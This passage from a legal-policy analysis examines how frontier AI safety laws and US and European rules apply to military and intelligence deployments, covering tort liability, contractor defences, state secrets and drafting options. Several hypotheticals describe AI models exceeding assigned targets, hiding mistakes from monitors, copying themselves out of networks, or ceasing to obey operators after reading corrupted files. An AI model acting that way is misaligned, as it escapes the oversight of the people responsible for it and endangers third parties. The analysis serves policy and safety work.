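Suppose the military authorises a frontier model to carry out an unsupervised cyberattack on a foreign network. The attack spreads to a hospital in Ohio, shuts down its equipment and injures a patient. On the broad reading of the federal-activity exclusion, the developer could have left this risk out of its framework. The patient could try to sue the United States, the developer or both.

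The United States is immune from suit unless Congress consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for the negligence of federal employees, with exceptions.

The discretionary-function exception protects decisions that involve policy judgement, even bad ones. An official's decision to use AI for the attack, or to accept a certain risk of error, would probably be protected. The exception wouldn't apply if a binding military rule required an officer to approve each new target and the officer ignored that rule, because the officer had no discretion.

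The combatant-activities exception covers claims arising from the military's combatant activities during wartime, so it might not cover a cyberattack on a country that the United States isn't fighting. Even if it doesn't, the patient's claim could still fail under the exception for discretionary decisions.

The act also excludes claims for injuries suffered in a foreign country. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), soldiers can't use it for injuries connected with their service. It doesn't make the government liable for a contractor's negligence. For many victims, the developer is therefore the only realistic defendant.

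### Whether an omission from the framework affects a negligence claim

To prove negligence, the patient must show that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty and that the breach caused her injury. Both state acts preserve duties under other laws, so the federal-activity exclusion doesn't permit a developer to be careless.

The exclusion takes one argument away from a plaintiff suing the developer. In California, a defendant that breaks a safety law is presumed negligent if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered and to protect people like the plaintiff. If the developer was allowed to leave the risk out of its framework, the omission doesn't break the law, so it doesn't create that presumption. The developer can also argue that it took reasonable care because it did everything the state required, though courts usually treat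 compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it.

The omission could also help the patient. Suppose the developer's tests for commercial customers showed that the model sometimes attacked computers outside its assigned targets. If the developer then supplied the model for military cyberattacks without considering the same fault, the patient could argue that the developer knew of the danger and ignored it. An internal email stating that the military version needed no testing because the law excluded it would support her argument.

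She could also quote the legislatures' findings in both acts that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Findings don't create a duty by themselves, but they make it harder to argue that the framework was meant to be a developer's entire responsibility.

An omission by itself probably weakens an injured plaintiff's claim slightly, because she loses a possible presumption and a document showing what the developer knew. The omission strengthens her claim if other evidence shows that the developer knew about the risk. Either way, she must prove that a proper assessment would have led to a change that prevented her injury.

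The developer could try to blame the military. RAISE expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In states that let a jury assign part of the fault to someone who isn't a defendant, the patient might be unable to recover the military's share of her damages from either the developer or the government.

### The government-contractor defence

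Even if the developer was negligent, the contractor defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* may protect it. The defence requires that the government set precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned the government about dangers only the supplier knew of. In *Boyle*, the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military contract required it to open outward.

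An AI developer will often struggle to show that the government approved precise specifications. An agency can specify which requests a model must answer, but nobody writes specifications for unexpected behaviour. The defence also generally doesn't cover a "stock model", as the majority repeated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). That term would describe a chatbot if the Pentagon buys the same version that a bank does.

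*Hencely* also shows how the defence works when a contractor departs from its instructions. In 2016 a Taliban operative working under the military contractor Fluor detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The blast permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the operative properly. Hencely sued Fluor, but a federal appeals court blocked the case because it arose from combat activities under military command.

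The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the suit could continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), plaintiffs now have to show that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted.

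Applied to AI, this suggests the following results.

| Cause of the harm | Would the defence probably succeed? |
|---|---|
| The model carried out an attack exactly as officers ordered | Yes |
| The agency specified fewer refusals, the developer warned of the danger, and the missing refusals caused the harm | Yes |
| A fault in the standard commercial model caused an accident | No |
| The model ignored an order to stop | No |
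| The developer failed to carry out monitoring that its contract required | No |

The Ohio patient's case falls between these. If the officers accepted a known risk that the attack would spread, the developer can argue that she is really challenging their decision. If they ordered an attack on one network and the model entered others on its own, the government didn't direct the conduct that injured her. The developer would then have to defend its own work, such as how it trained the model to stay within its instructions.

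*Hencely* also gives some support to the narrow reading of the federal-activity exclusion. The majority asked whether the conduct could reasonably count as the military's own, and a state court could ask the same question about an "activity of the federal government". A strike the military ordered would count as its own conduct, but a model's escape would not. The comparison is limited because the justices were deciding when federal law displaces a lawsuit, not what a state legislature meant by those words.

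The developer might also rely on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which the Supreme Court protected a contractor that had washed away a landowner's property while building dikes under military orders. The *Yearsley* defence covers only acts that the government validly authorised. In February 2026 the Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that it is a defence to liability and doesn't exempt the contractor from trial, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). A developer that loses the argument before trial must therefore wait for a final judgment to appeal. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that the federal government supported the plaintiffs against its own contractor in *GEO Group*.

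Congress could change these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) suggests Congress could block suits over contractors' combat activities, as it already has for atomic weapons testing, or limit protection to contractors that followed specific orders.

### The state-secrets privilege

Even if the patient has a good claim and the developer has no defence, the case could fail because the evidence is secret. The state-secrets privilege lets the federal government keep evidence out of court if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. Only the government can claim the privilege, but it can intervene in a suit between a patient and a developer to do so.

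The Supreme Court set out the modern rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber testing secret equipment crashed and killed three civilian engineers. Their widows asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally and that a judge must decide whether the claim is justified, but it upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report. The families obtained a declassified copy about 50 years later. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment.

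The patient can continue her case without the military records if other evidence proves that the developer ignored a fault in its public model. A judge will normally dismiss the case if she can't prove her claim without the secrets, if the developer needs them for a valid defence, or if any trial would risk revealing them. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against a private company accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret detention programme, before the plaintiffs could gather evidence.

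The three dissenting justices in *Hencely* worried that contractors would try to blame the military by demanding sensitive documents and questioning commanders. An AI case could raise the same problem, because a developer might need the agency's orders to prove that its model had followed them. If the government withheld those orders and they supported a valid defence, the developer could win without proving that defence to a jury.

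The patient's best evidence may therefore be documents from outside the secret deployment, such as the developer's published framework, its transparency report and any tests of the commercial model from before the government became involved. If the developer trained a separate model only for the military, she would have far less evidence.

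## What rules governments apply to their own AI use

The main justification for the exclusions is that other law already covers government use of AI. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act makes this argument, citing international law and national security rules. The California and New York legislatures didn't explain their exclusions, but defenders could cite the Pentagon's own rules on weapons and testing.

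The argument is about half right. American and European governments have many rules on whom they may watch, arrest or attack, and those rules still apply when an AI system does some of the work. Far fewer rules require anyone to check whether a model can escape its operators' control or help someone make a nerve agent. Most of the American rules that do are executive policies, which a president can withdraw.

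If an intelligence agency uses a model to search intercepted emails, rules about lawful use determine whether it needs a warrant, how long it may keep the emails and whether an officer must check the results. The agency could follow all these rules and still not know that the model would help a disgruntled analyst design a pathogen, or that it hides its mistakes from the people monitoring it. Safety frameworks are meant to find and limit dangers like these.

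### Presidential memoranda

Current US policy comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role. These agencies must test their AI systems and ensure that the systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor and correct a system, so the policy addresses loss of control in general terms.

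The memorandum leaves the details to later documents. Officials had until 3 September to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and until 3 October to produce a joint risk-management strategy and standard testing methods. Some of this material may be classified, so outsiders can't easily tell what tests the agencies now run. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but none of its other provisions uses the term.

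Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, is fairly favourable about the policy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He thinks it treats both speed and safeguards as requirements, though he wants Congress to write its main elements into law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects that the policy gives agencies little guidance on protecting constitutional rights. EPIC is right about the published text, which makes commanders and agency heads accountable but sets out no procedure. Nguyen's view could still prove right if the later documents set demanding requirements.

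A president can replace the whole policy without Congress, as Trump did. His memorandum rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance, which lasted less than 20 months, had prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of others. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and full of "ideological mandates". Nobody can sue to enforce the new policy, because it expressly creates no legal rights.

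One of its terms could hinder a developer's safety work. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model it has sold to both the public and the Air Force could fix the public version the same day but would need permission to fix the Air Force's copy. A developer that promises in its framework to correct such faults everywhere within a week should exempt government copies or negotiate approval in advance.

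### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's most detailed rules cover weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. They appear in AGORA's copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. Each weapon must go through realistic testing, and must do so again if machine learning later changes how it operates. Military lawyers must also review each weapon. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to the Department of Defense's announcement of the rewrite.

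This is a stronger check than a safety framework in one respect. The senior officials can refuse permission, whereas under SB 53 and RAISE the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release.

But the directive covers little of what governments do with frontier models. It doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, so it leaves out the case in which the state laws' federal-activity exclusion matters most, a cyberattack that the military authorises a model to carry out on its own. The senior review wouldn't normally cover the Air Force planning tool described earlier either, because officers approve each strike. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) adds that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because Pentagon policy classifies them that way.

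The directive's central phrase is also vague. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch (2023) found no clear explanation of what is appropriate or who decides.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Since December 2025, the Defense Department has had to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration, according to AGORA. Congress can object, but the requirement doesn't let it block a waiver.

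Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The 2023 version applies until it does.

### What Congress has required

Statutes are harder to withdraw. Congress included several AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1533 created a Pentagon team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles.

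Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA is the closest American equivalent to a developer's framework, and a president can't repeal it. But the Pentagon writes the standards and applies them to itself. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems, so an agency could use a model for two years before the team assesses it, and the team ends by 2030.

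Section 1513 requires cyber and physical security standards for the department's AI, and Lawfare notes that these will become requirements in procurement contracts. Such requirements could bind a developer more firmly than its own promises to protect model weights, because a contracting officer can check compliance and withhold payment. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to study the direction and risks of advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

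None of these provisions creates a general duty to report AI incidents, but the National Defense Authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 might. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also turn the directive's review process into law. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but only the committee had acted in the Senate, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the bill by its number, which suggests that it had not yet become law.

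The Pentagon may not wait for Congress to legislate. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo about a new command for drones and other autonomous systems. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### Civilian agencies

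Other federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train its operators. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing but must report the waiver to OMB.

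M-25-21 exempts national security systems. Federal law defines these by function, so the category includes intelligence, weapons and military command systems but not routine payroll or personnel software. An Air Force chatbot that answers questions about pay could therefore fall under the civilian rules, while an Air Force system that sorts satellite images would not. The policy Trump ordered for national security systems should match the civilian rules only "to the extent appropriate".

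| US rule | Risk assessment | Testing before use | Incident reports | Review outside the executive | Can the executive waive or withdraw it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | Strategy ordered | Yes | Left to later policy | None | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior and legal review of covered weapons | Yes | None specified | Congress learns of waivers | Yes |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act | Yes | Yes, under the Pentagon's own procedures | None specified | Briefing to Congress | Can't withdraw it, but sets the standards |
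| M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Yes, for high-impact AI | Internal monitoring | None | Yes |

Ordinary accident rules fill part of the gap on incidents. In the Nevada depot example, the military would have to record and investigate the technicians' injuries whether or not AI had caused them. But those rules don't require the military to tell the model's developer, which may be the only party able to fix the fault for other customers.

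### Who checks American agencies

Inspectors general are the most practical overseers of secret deployments, because they have cleared staff and can demand an agency's records. They can recommend changes but can't block a deployment. The defense secretary can stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national-security grounds, but Congress must be told. A president can also remove an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

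The Pentagon also has an operational testing office, which Congress created to give itself and the defense secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. The Senate committee's bill would put this office in charge of testing autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold funding. Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees informed of their activities. An individual member has much less power. A week after Trump ordered the new weapons directive, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with questions about any change that would shorten testing or limit human judgment (Gallego (2026)). Hegseth was not legally required to answer.

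Courts mostly consider whether a particular use is lawful. For example, a special federal court approves some foreign-intelligence surveillance, but it is not responsible for testing whether the software used to analyse the results might deceive its operators.

### Data protection and human rights in Europe

A system that falls under the EU exclusion can still be subject to data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also excludes national security, but Vogiatzoglou, writing in Verfassungsblog, reads that exclusion as covering only purely governmental processing. The regulation can apply if a private company collected the data or processes it for a ministry.

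Suppose a company hosts an AI tool that searches phone records for a European intelligence service. If the GDPR applies, it requires an assessment of the risks to the people in those records before high-risk processing starts. A leak that threatens those people must normally be reported to the data-protection authority within 72 hours. For security reasons, national law may limit the separate duty to tell the people affected, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

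Vogiatzoglou adds that systems are not covered if they handle only data about people outside the EU. That exemption seems too broad for intelligence suppliers, because the GDPR covers a company established in the EU wherever the people in its data live, although the national-security exclusion may still apply.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU country and has no general exclusion for national security. A state may interfere with privacy to protect national security, but only if the law provides for the interference and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required an independent body to authorise bulk interception at the outset, with supervision during the operation and review afterwards. Those requirements would still apply if a model replaced human analysts.

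The Court usually acts years later, after an applicant has tried the national courts. It can find that a state committed a violation and order it to pay compensation. It has no procedure for checking a model before an agency installs it. Its cases concern harm to people's rights, so it would be hard to bring a case over the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt.

### The Dutch intelligence act

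The Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 is the best example in Constantino and van der Linden of a national law that might make the AI Act unnecessary. By their account, articles 8 and 9 let the general intelligence service, the AIVD, use data and algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order. Article 24 requires measures to ensure that the service's data is accurate and complete and its algorithms are sound.

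They also describe a scenario in which an AI tool that searches public sources flags the wrong person, the service gets permission to watch him, and he faces prosecution for a crime he didn't commit.

Several safeguards in the Dutch act could catch this error. The service should have checked the quality of the tool, and the act prohibits measures against a person based solely on automated data analysis. To tap his phone, the service would need a minister's permission, and an independent committee, the TIB, would have to find that permission lawful before the tap began. A second body, the CTIVD, can inspect the operation and decide complaints. In 2021 it reported on similar technology, automated tools for searching open sources.

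Constantino and van der Linden suggest that such requirements may match Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act, on human oversight and on accuracy and robustness. That is plausible, but those articles apply to high-risk systems. Article 55 requires a model's developer to look for systemic risks, and the Dutch act has no counterpart to it. If the model inside the search tool tried to copy itself out of the AIVD's network, the CTIVD could investigate once it found out, but the act does not specifically require anyone to report the attempt.

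Other countries may have weaker laws, and a Dutch safeguard doesn't help someone whom another country's service has wrongly flagged. Constantino and van der Linden also worry that secrecy could leave tools without proper testing against cyberattacks.

### The law of armed conflict

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act relies mainly on international law to govern military uses. Armed forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States hasn't joined, but its policy requires a similar review.

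These rules cover some failures of the model itself. A military may not use an autonomous weapon that it can't aim at a specific target, whatever the cause of the fault. But a weapons review doesn't have to examine whether thieves could use the model's weights to attack a power grid.

Constantino and van der Linden doubt that an AI system can reliably tell fighters from civilians. They acknowledge that AI might improve military decisions, in which case refusing to use it could be irresponsible. They are more pessimistic about enforcement, because it comes years later, if at all, and AI can make it harder to establish who was responsible.

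### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. States that ratify the treaty must assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide effective oversight. The treaty covers public authorities and private companies acting for them, so it could have filled part of the gap that the EU exclusion leaves.

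Under Article 3, a state doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. The December 2023 draft that Constantino and van der Linden discuss would have exempted only "essential" security interests, but the final text omits that word.

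The condition about international law adds little for EU countries, since the European Convention on Human Rights already binds them, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that national security exempts its AI systems from human-rights law. Vogiatzoglou finds the exclusion hard to justify because the older convention has none.

### Comparison with the framework duties

| Duty of a large developer | Closest rule for US agencies | Closest rule for European agencies |
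|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Pentagon assessment framework, with no statutory list of dangers such as biological weapons | Weapons reviews and data-protection assessments, for narrower risks |
| Set thresholds and add safeguards | Agency policy and contract terms | National policy |
| Protect model weights | Security standards in defence contracts | National secrecy and security rules |
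| Publish the method | Some policies are public | Intelligence statutes are public; the tests may be secret |
| Report serious incidents outside the organisation | No general AI duty | Personal-data breaches, where the GDPR applies |
| Answer to an outside enforcer | Congress, and courts in limited cases | Courts, data-protection authorities and bodies such as the CTIVD |

Government rules go further than the frameworks on several questions. A framework doesn't have to address whether an agency had a warrant or whether an attack would kill too many civilians. An AI developer is badly placed to judge either question, which is a good reason to leave both to other law.

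It is a weaker reason to excuse a developer from examining its own model. Some agencies could do that work better, particularly for nuclear weapons, where they have classified knowledge that the developer lacks. But the published American rules don't list the dangers an agency must test for, and the European rules described here were written for other purposes. If an agency uses a modified version of a commercial model, the developer's tests of the original will reveal many of its dangerous capabilities. A model trained only for the government may have no such tests, and the public would have to trust that the agency chose to run its own.

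## How a law could be drafted to cover or exclude government deployments

A legislator writing a frontier AI law has to decide whether a developer keeps its duties when the customer is an army or an intelligence service. The law can exclude deployments by purpose, as the EU does, or exclude a kind of risk, as California and New York do. It can also let government contracts override it where the two conflict, or cover every deployment and send the secret details to officials with security clearances.

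Congress faces this choice now. Members have put forward three serious frontier AI bills: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

### Reasons to leave government use out

State and EU lawmakers have limited powers. California can't tell the Air Force which software to run, and the EU has no general authority over its members' intelligence services. But these limits protect governments, and the framework duties fall on companies. A state that makes a developer test its model for knowledge of nerve agents isn't regulating the Air Force just because the Air Force buys the model. A national legislature can't use limited powers to justify an exemption. Congress, for example, writes the Pentagon's budget and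 much of its purchasing law, so it needs another reason to exempt federal activity.

Secrecy is a better reason to exclude government deployments. Transparency reports can give clues about an agency's tasks, and an incident report could show an enemy how to attack a system. Suppose a developer reveals that its agent stops obeying operators after it reads a certain kind of corrupted file, and the Navy needs two months to patch its copies. During those two months, anyone who can get such a file onto a Navy network could use it to make the Navy's agents stop obeying their operators.

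Confidential reporting reduces this danger, but hackers could also target the regulator's files. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A database of faults in military AI would be at least as attractive to them. Still, the secrecy argument concerns only who may read the test results, so it gives a developer no reason to skip the tests.

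Defenders can also argue that other bodies already provide democratic control. Congressional committees and inspectors general oversee secret programmes, and a state attorney general who challenged a military deployment would be second-guessing officials who answer to the whole country. This argument is persuasive on whether an operation justifies its risks, but less so on whether the model can escape its operators' control, because committees and inspectors general don't routinely test models.

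### Reasons to cover it

Government versions of a model can be more dangerous than commercial ones. An agency may want a model that refuses fewer requests and has access to offensive hacking tools, a combination that would be reckless to offer the public. If the law excludes that version, the developer examines the safer product more carefully than the riskier one.

Outsiders are also least likely to notice a problem in government deployments. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Each of those sources is weaker when the work is classified. ARI doesn't discuss government use, but its argument is stronger there than for a public chatbot, which thousands of researchers can test.

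Critics also worry that developers will move work under the exclusion. They seem unlikely to do this with whole models, because a company won't give up commercial sales of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train just to avoid a $1 million penalty. More plausibly, a developer could run a risky internal project under a federal research contract, or let an agency classify its most embarrassing test results.

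The objection about harm by the state is harder to answer through a safety framework. A government can use AI to watch its political opponents, and if it controls the legislature, it can make the surveillance lawful first. An exclusion for lawful activity then protects the conduct that citizens most need someone to examine. But removing the exclusion wouldn't help much, because the California and New York acts define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. A developer's assessment, filed with the same government, would be a poor check anyway. Courts and legislators with access to the surveillance programme need to oversee it.

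### Excluding by purpose

A purpose test is easy for a purely military supplier to apply, and it assures the agency that no civilian regulator will ask about its tool. It also treats a ministry and its contractor alike. Problems arise when the purpose changes, as when the ministry in the example lent its intelligence tool to the border police.

South Korea also uses a purpose test. Article 4(2) of its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. The decree is useful because a supplier can look up whether its product qualifies, but it also lets the executive define its own exemption.

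The Korean and EU exclusions also treat commercial products differently. If "developed and used" means both, the Korean act still covers a chatbot built for the public when the army adopts it, because it wasn't developed solely for defence. The EU exclusion exempts the army's use of the same chatbot if that use is exclusively military. The Korean exclusion also refers to AI generally rather than to AI systems, which leaves less room for the European dispute about the model inside the system.

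A drafter who prefers a purpose test could fix its worst defect by requiring suppliers to keep records. The supplier of an excluded system would document its tests and store the records securely, without showing them to a regulator. If police later borrowed the system, they could use those records. This would add little work for a supplier that tests its product anyway.

### Excluding a kind of risk

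The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, follows the states' method and excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk, in nearly the same words as California and New York. Since Congress has the power to regulate federal agencies' suppliers, the phrase may simply have been copied with the rest of the definition, as it apparently was in New York.

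The exclusion matters more in the July federal bill. Unlike the state acts, the bill covers help in developing a "cyber weapon" on the same terms as help with a nuclear weapon, with no condition about human oversight. Without the exclusion, a developer would have to assess the risk from military hackers who use its model to write attack software, even if the hackers check every line.

The exclusion could also limit the government's emergency powers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The bill defines that term through catastrophic risk, so the exclusion applies to it too. On the broad reading, the Secretary couldn't use an emergency order against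 a model that escaped while an agency was lawfully running it. This is also the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on those grounds, according to the summary. The military could presumably still shut down its own copy of a model, but a drafter should state this.

Trahan released a revised bill in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. If the revision keeps the July exclusion, a developer might not have to assess the risk of a federal laboratory using the developer's model to automate AI research. That would be odd, because an AI that improves itself out of human control is dangerous regardless of who funds the computing.

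The better solution is to define the exclusion by what the government intends. A legislator could exclude "harm that a federal agency lawfully intends to cause" and add that the exclusion never applies to theft of a model's weights or to a model acting against its operators' instructions. This would leave warhead design and authorised cyberattacks to the military, while the developer would still have to assess the risk of a model escaping. A court would still have to decide whether the Air Force "intended" damage that its officers expected but didn't want, so the drafter should address such side effects explicitly.

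### Yielding to contracts

An exemption for conflicts with government contracts is more precise than a general exclusion, and it spares the developer from choosing between a state penalty and a breach of contract. But the agency and the developer may both prefer not to disclose information.

A legislature could keep the benefit but set tighter conditions. It could let a contract override only duties to publish or report, not the duty to test or the protection for whistleblowers. It could require a senior official to certify that the contract term is necessary for national security, and require the developer to tell the regulator that it is withholding information. The certificate should also cover terms that reach the developer through a cloud firm. Congress already gets notice of Pentagon waivers for autonomous weapons, so a notice rule for AI contracts would have some precedent.

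California can't force a federal official to sign a certificate, but it can refuse to recognise a conflict unless the developer produces one. Agencies might resent this, though federal secrecy law would still protect their classified information.

The July FRONTIER Act gives contracts a smaller role. If a deployment is subject to confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security", the developer may delay publishing its transparency report on that deployment, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of the deployment. The developer's other duties still apply.

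The wording needs some changes. "Security" on its own could cover a bank's private contract as well as the Navy's. The delay lasts until "such model" is first deployed without secrecy obligations, so the developer would never have to publish a report on a model that only the Navy ever uses. If the developer fine-tunes a model that is already public, someone could argue that "such model" has already been openly deployed and that the developer can't delay the report on the Navy's version. A drafter could refer to the version supplied instead of "such model" and require a short public notice after, say, three years.

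### Covering everything with a protected channel

The rest of the July bill comes closest to the fourth design. A developer may redact a public document to protect national security, but must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which California and New York don't require. Incident reports are due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

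The channel could let classified information reach people without clearances in two ways. First, state attorneys general can opt in to receive incident reports, and most of them lack clearances. The Under Secretary may write rules for sending the reports securely, but those rules wouldn't make uncleared recipients eligible to read the reports. Second, the largest developers must hire private inspectors, who get access to unredacted material. The bill lets developers impose security rules on these inspectors, but only to protect trade secrets and business information. For the separate yearly compliance audit, it also lists national security as a ground. The simplest fix is to license at least one inspection firm with cleared staff and let it handle all the classified work.

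A deeper problem with a protected channel is that the customer and the regulator can both answer to the president, who could tell the Commerce Department to ignore a fault that embarrasses the Pentagon. The White House is already building a channel with the same weakness. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting, in October, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). These officials can read anything, but they also represent the agencies that use the models. Sending a copy of each serious report to the congressional intelligence or armed services committees would let someone outside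 the executive branch ask questions.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, goes further and would write separate rules for defence AI. Developers would have to document the risks and pass independent testing before a high-risk military or intelligence deployment. They would also have to report known risks and significant incidents to the government, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the harm. The proposal overlooks the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons when it claims that AI has no rules equivalent to those for weapons, but separate rules would still add a good deal for cyber and planning tools. The proposal also notes that the Pentagon stations inspectors inside weapons factories, which suggests that placing cleared examiners at an AI company would be less unusual than it sounds.

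The EU can't copy this design directly, because a secret report to the Commission would raise the objection that national security is the responsibility of the member states. It could instead require each member state to name a security-cleared national body to receive reports from developers. In the Netherlands, the committee that already inspects the intelligence services could receive them. The Commission would get only an unclassified description of any fault that might affect other customers. EU law would still impose a duty inside a security service's supply chain, and France, for one, would probably object.

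### What MONITOR and SAFE would add

MONITOR would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. Its effect on government use would depend largely on what counts as a release. If the term covers only public launches, a model built solely for the Army would not need a license. If it also covers supply to a single customer, the Commerce Department could delay a purchase that the defense secretary wants, and the president would have to settle the dispute.

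SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. This timing suits customers who do secret work, because evaluators could examine the Army's version at the developer's offices before anyone connects it to a classified network. Much of what they found would be about the model rather than the Army's mission. Some evaluators would still need security clearances, because a developer may fine-tune a version on classified data.

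SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help the Ohio hospital patient in the earlier example, who was injured when a military cyberattack spread. Judges created the contractor defence, so Congress can override it. If the sponsors want to override it, they should say so in the bill, because a court might otherwise assume that Congress meant to keep the defence.

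*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced SAFE on 19 November. In the announcement, the sponsors promise incident reporting and emergency powers but don't mention government customers. Representative Don Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text. It would be much easier to add a sentence on classified deployments now than after an agency has signed contracts that depend on the law not having one.

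The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors' summary named SB 53 and RAISE as targets. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer could owe a full report to a cleared federal office and a minimal unclassified one to California, unless California accepts the federal report as a substitute.

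### A sample problem: loss of control on a classified network

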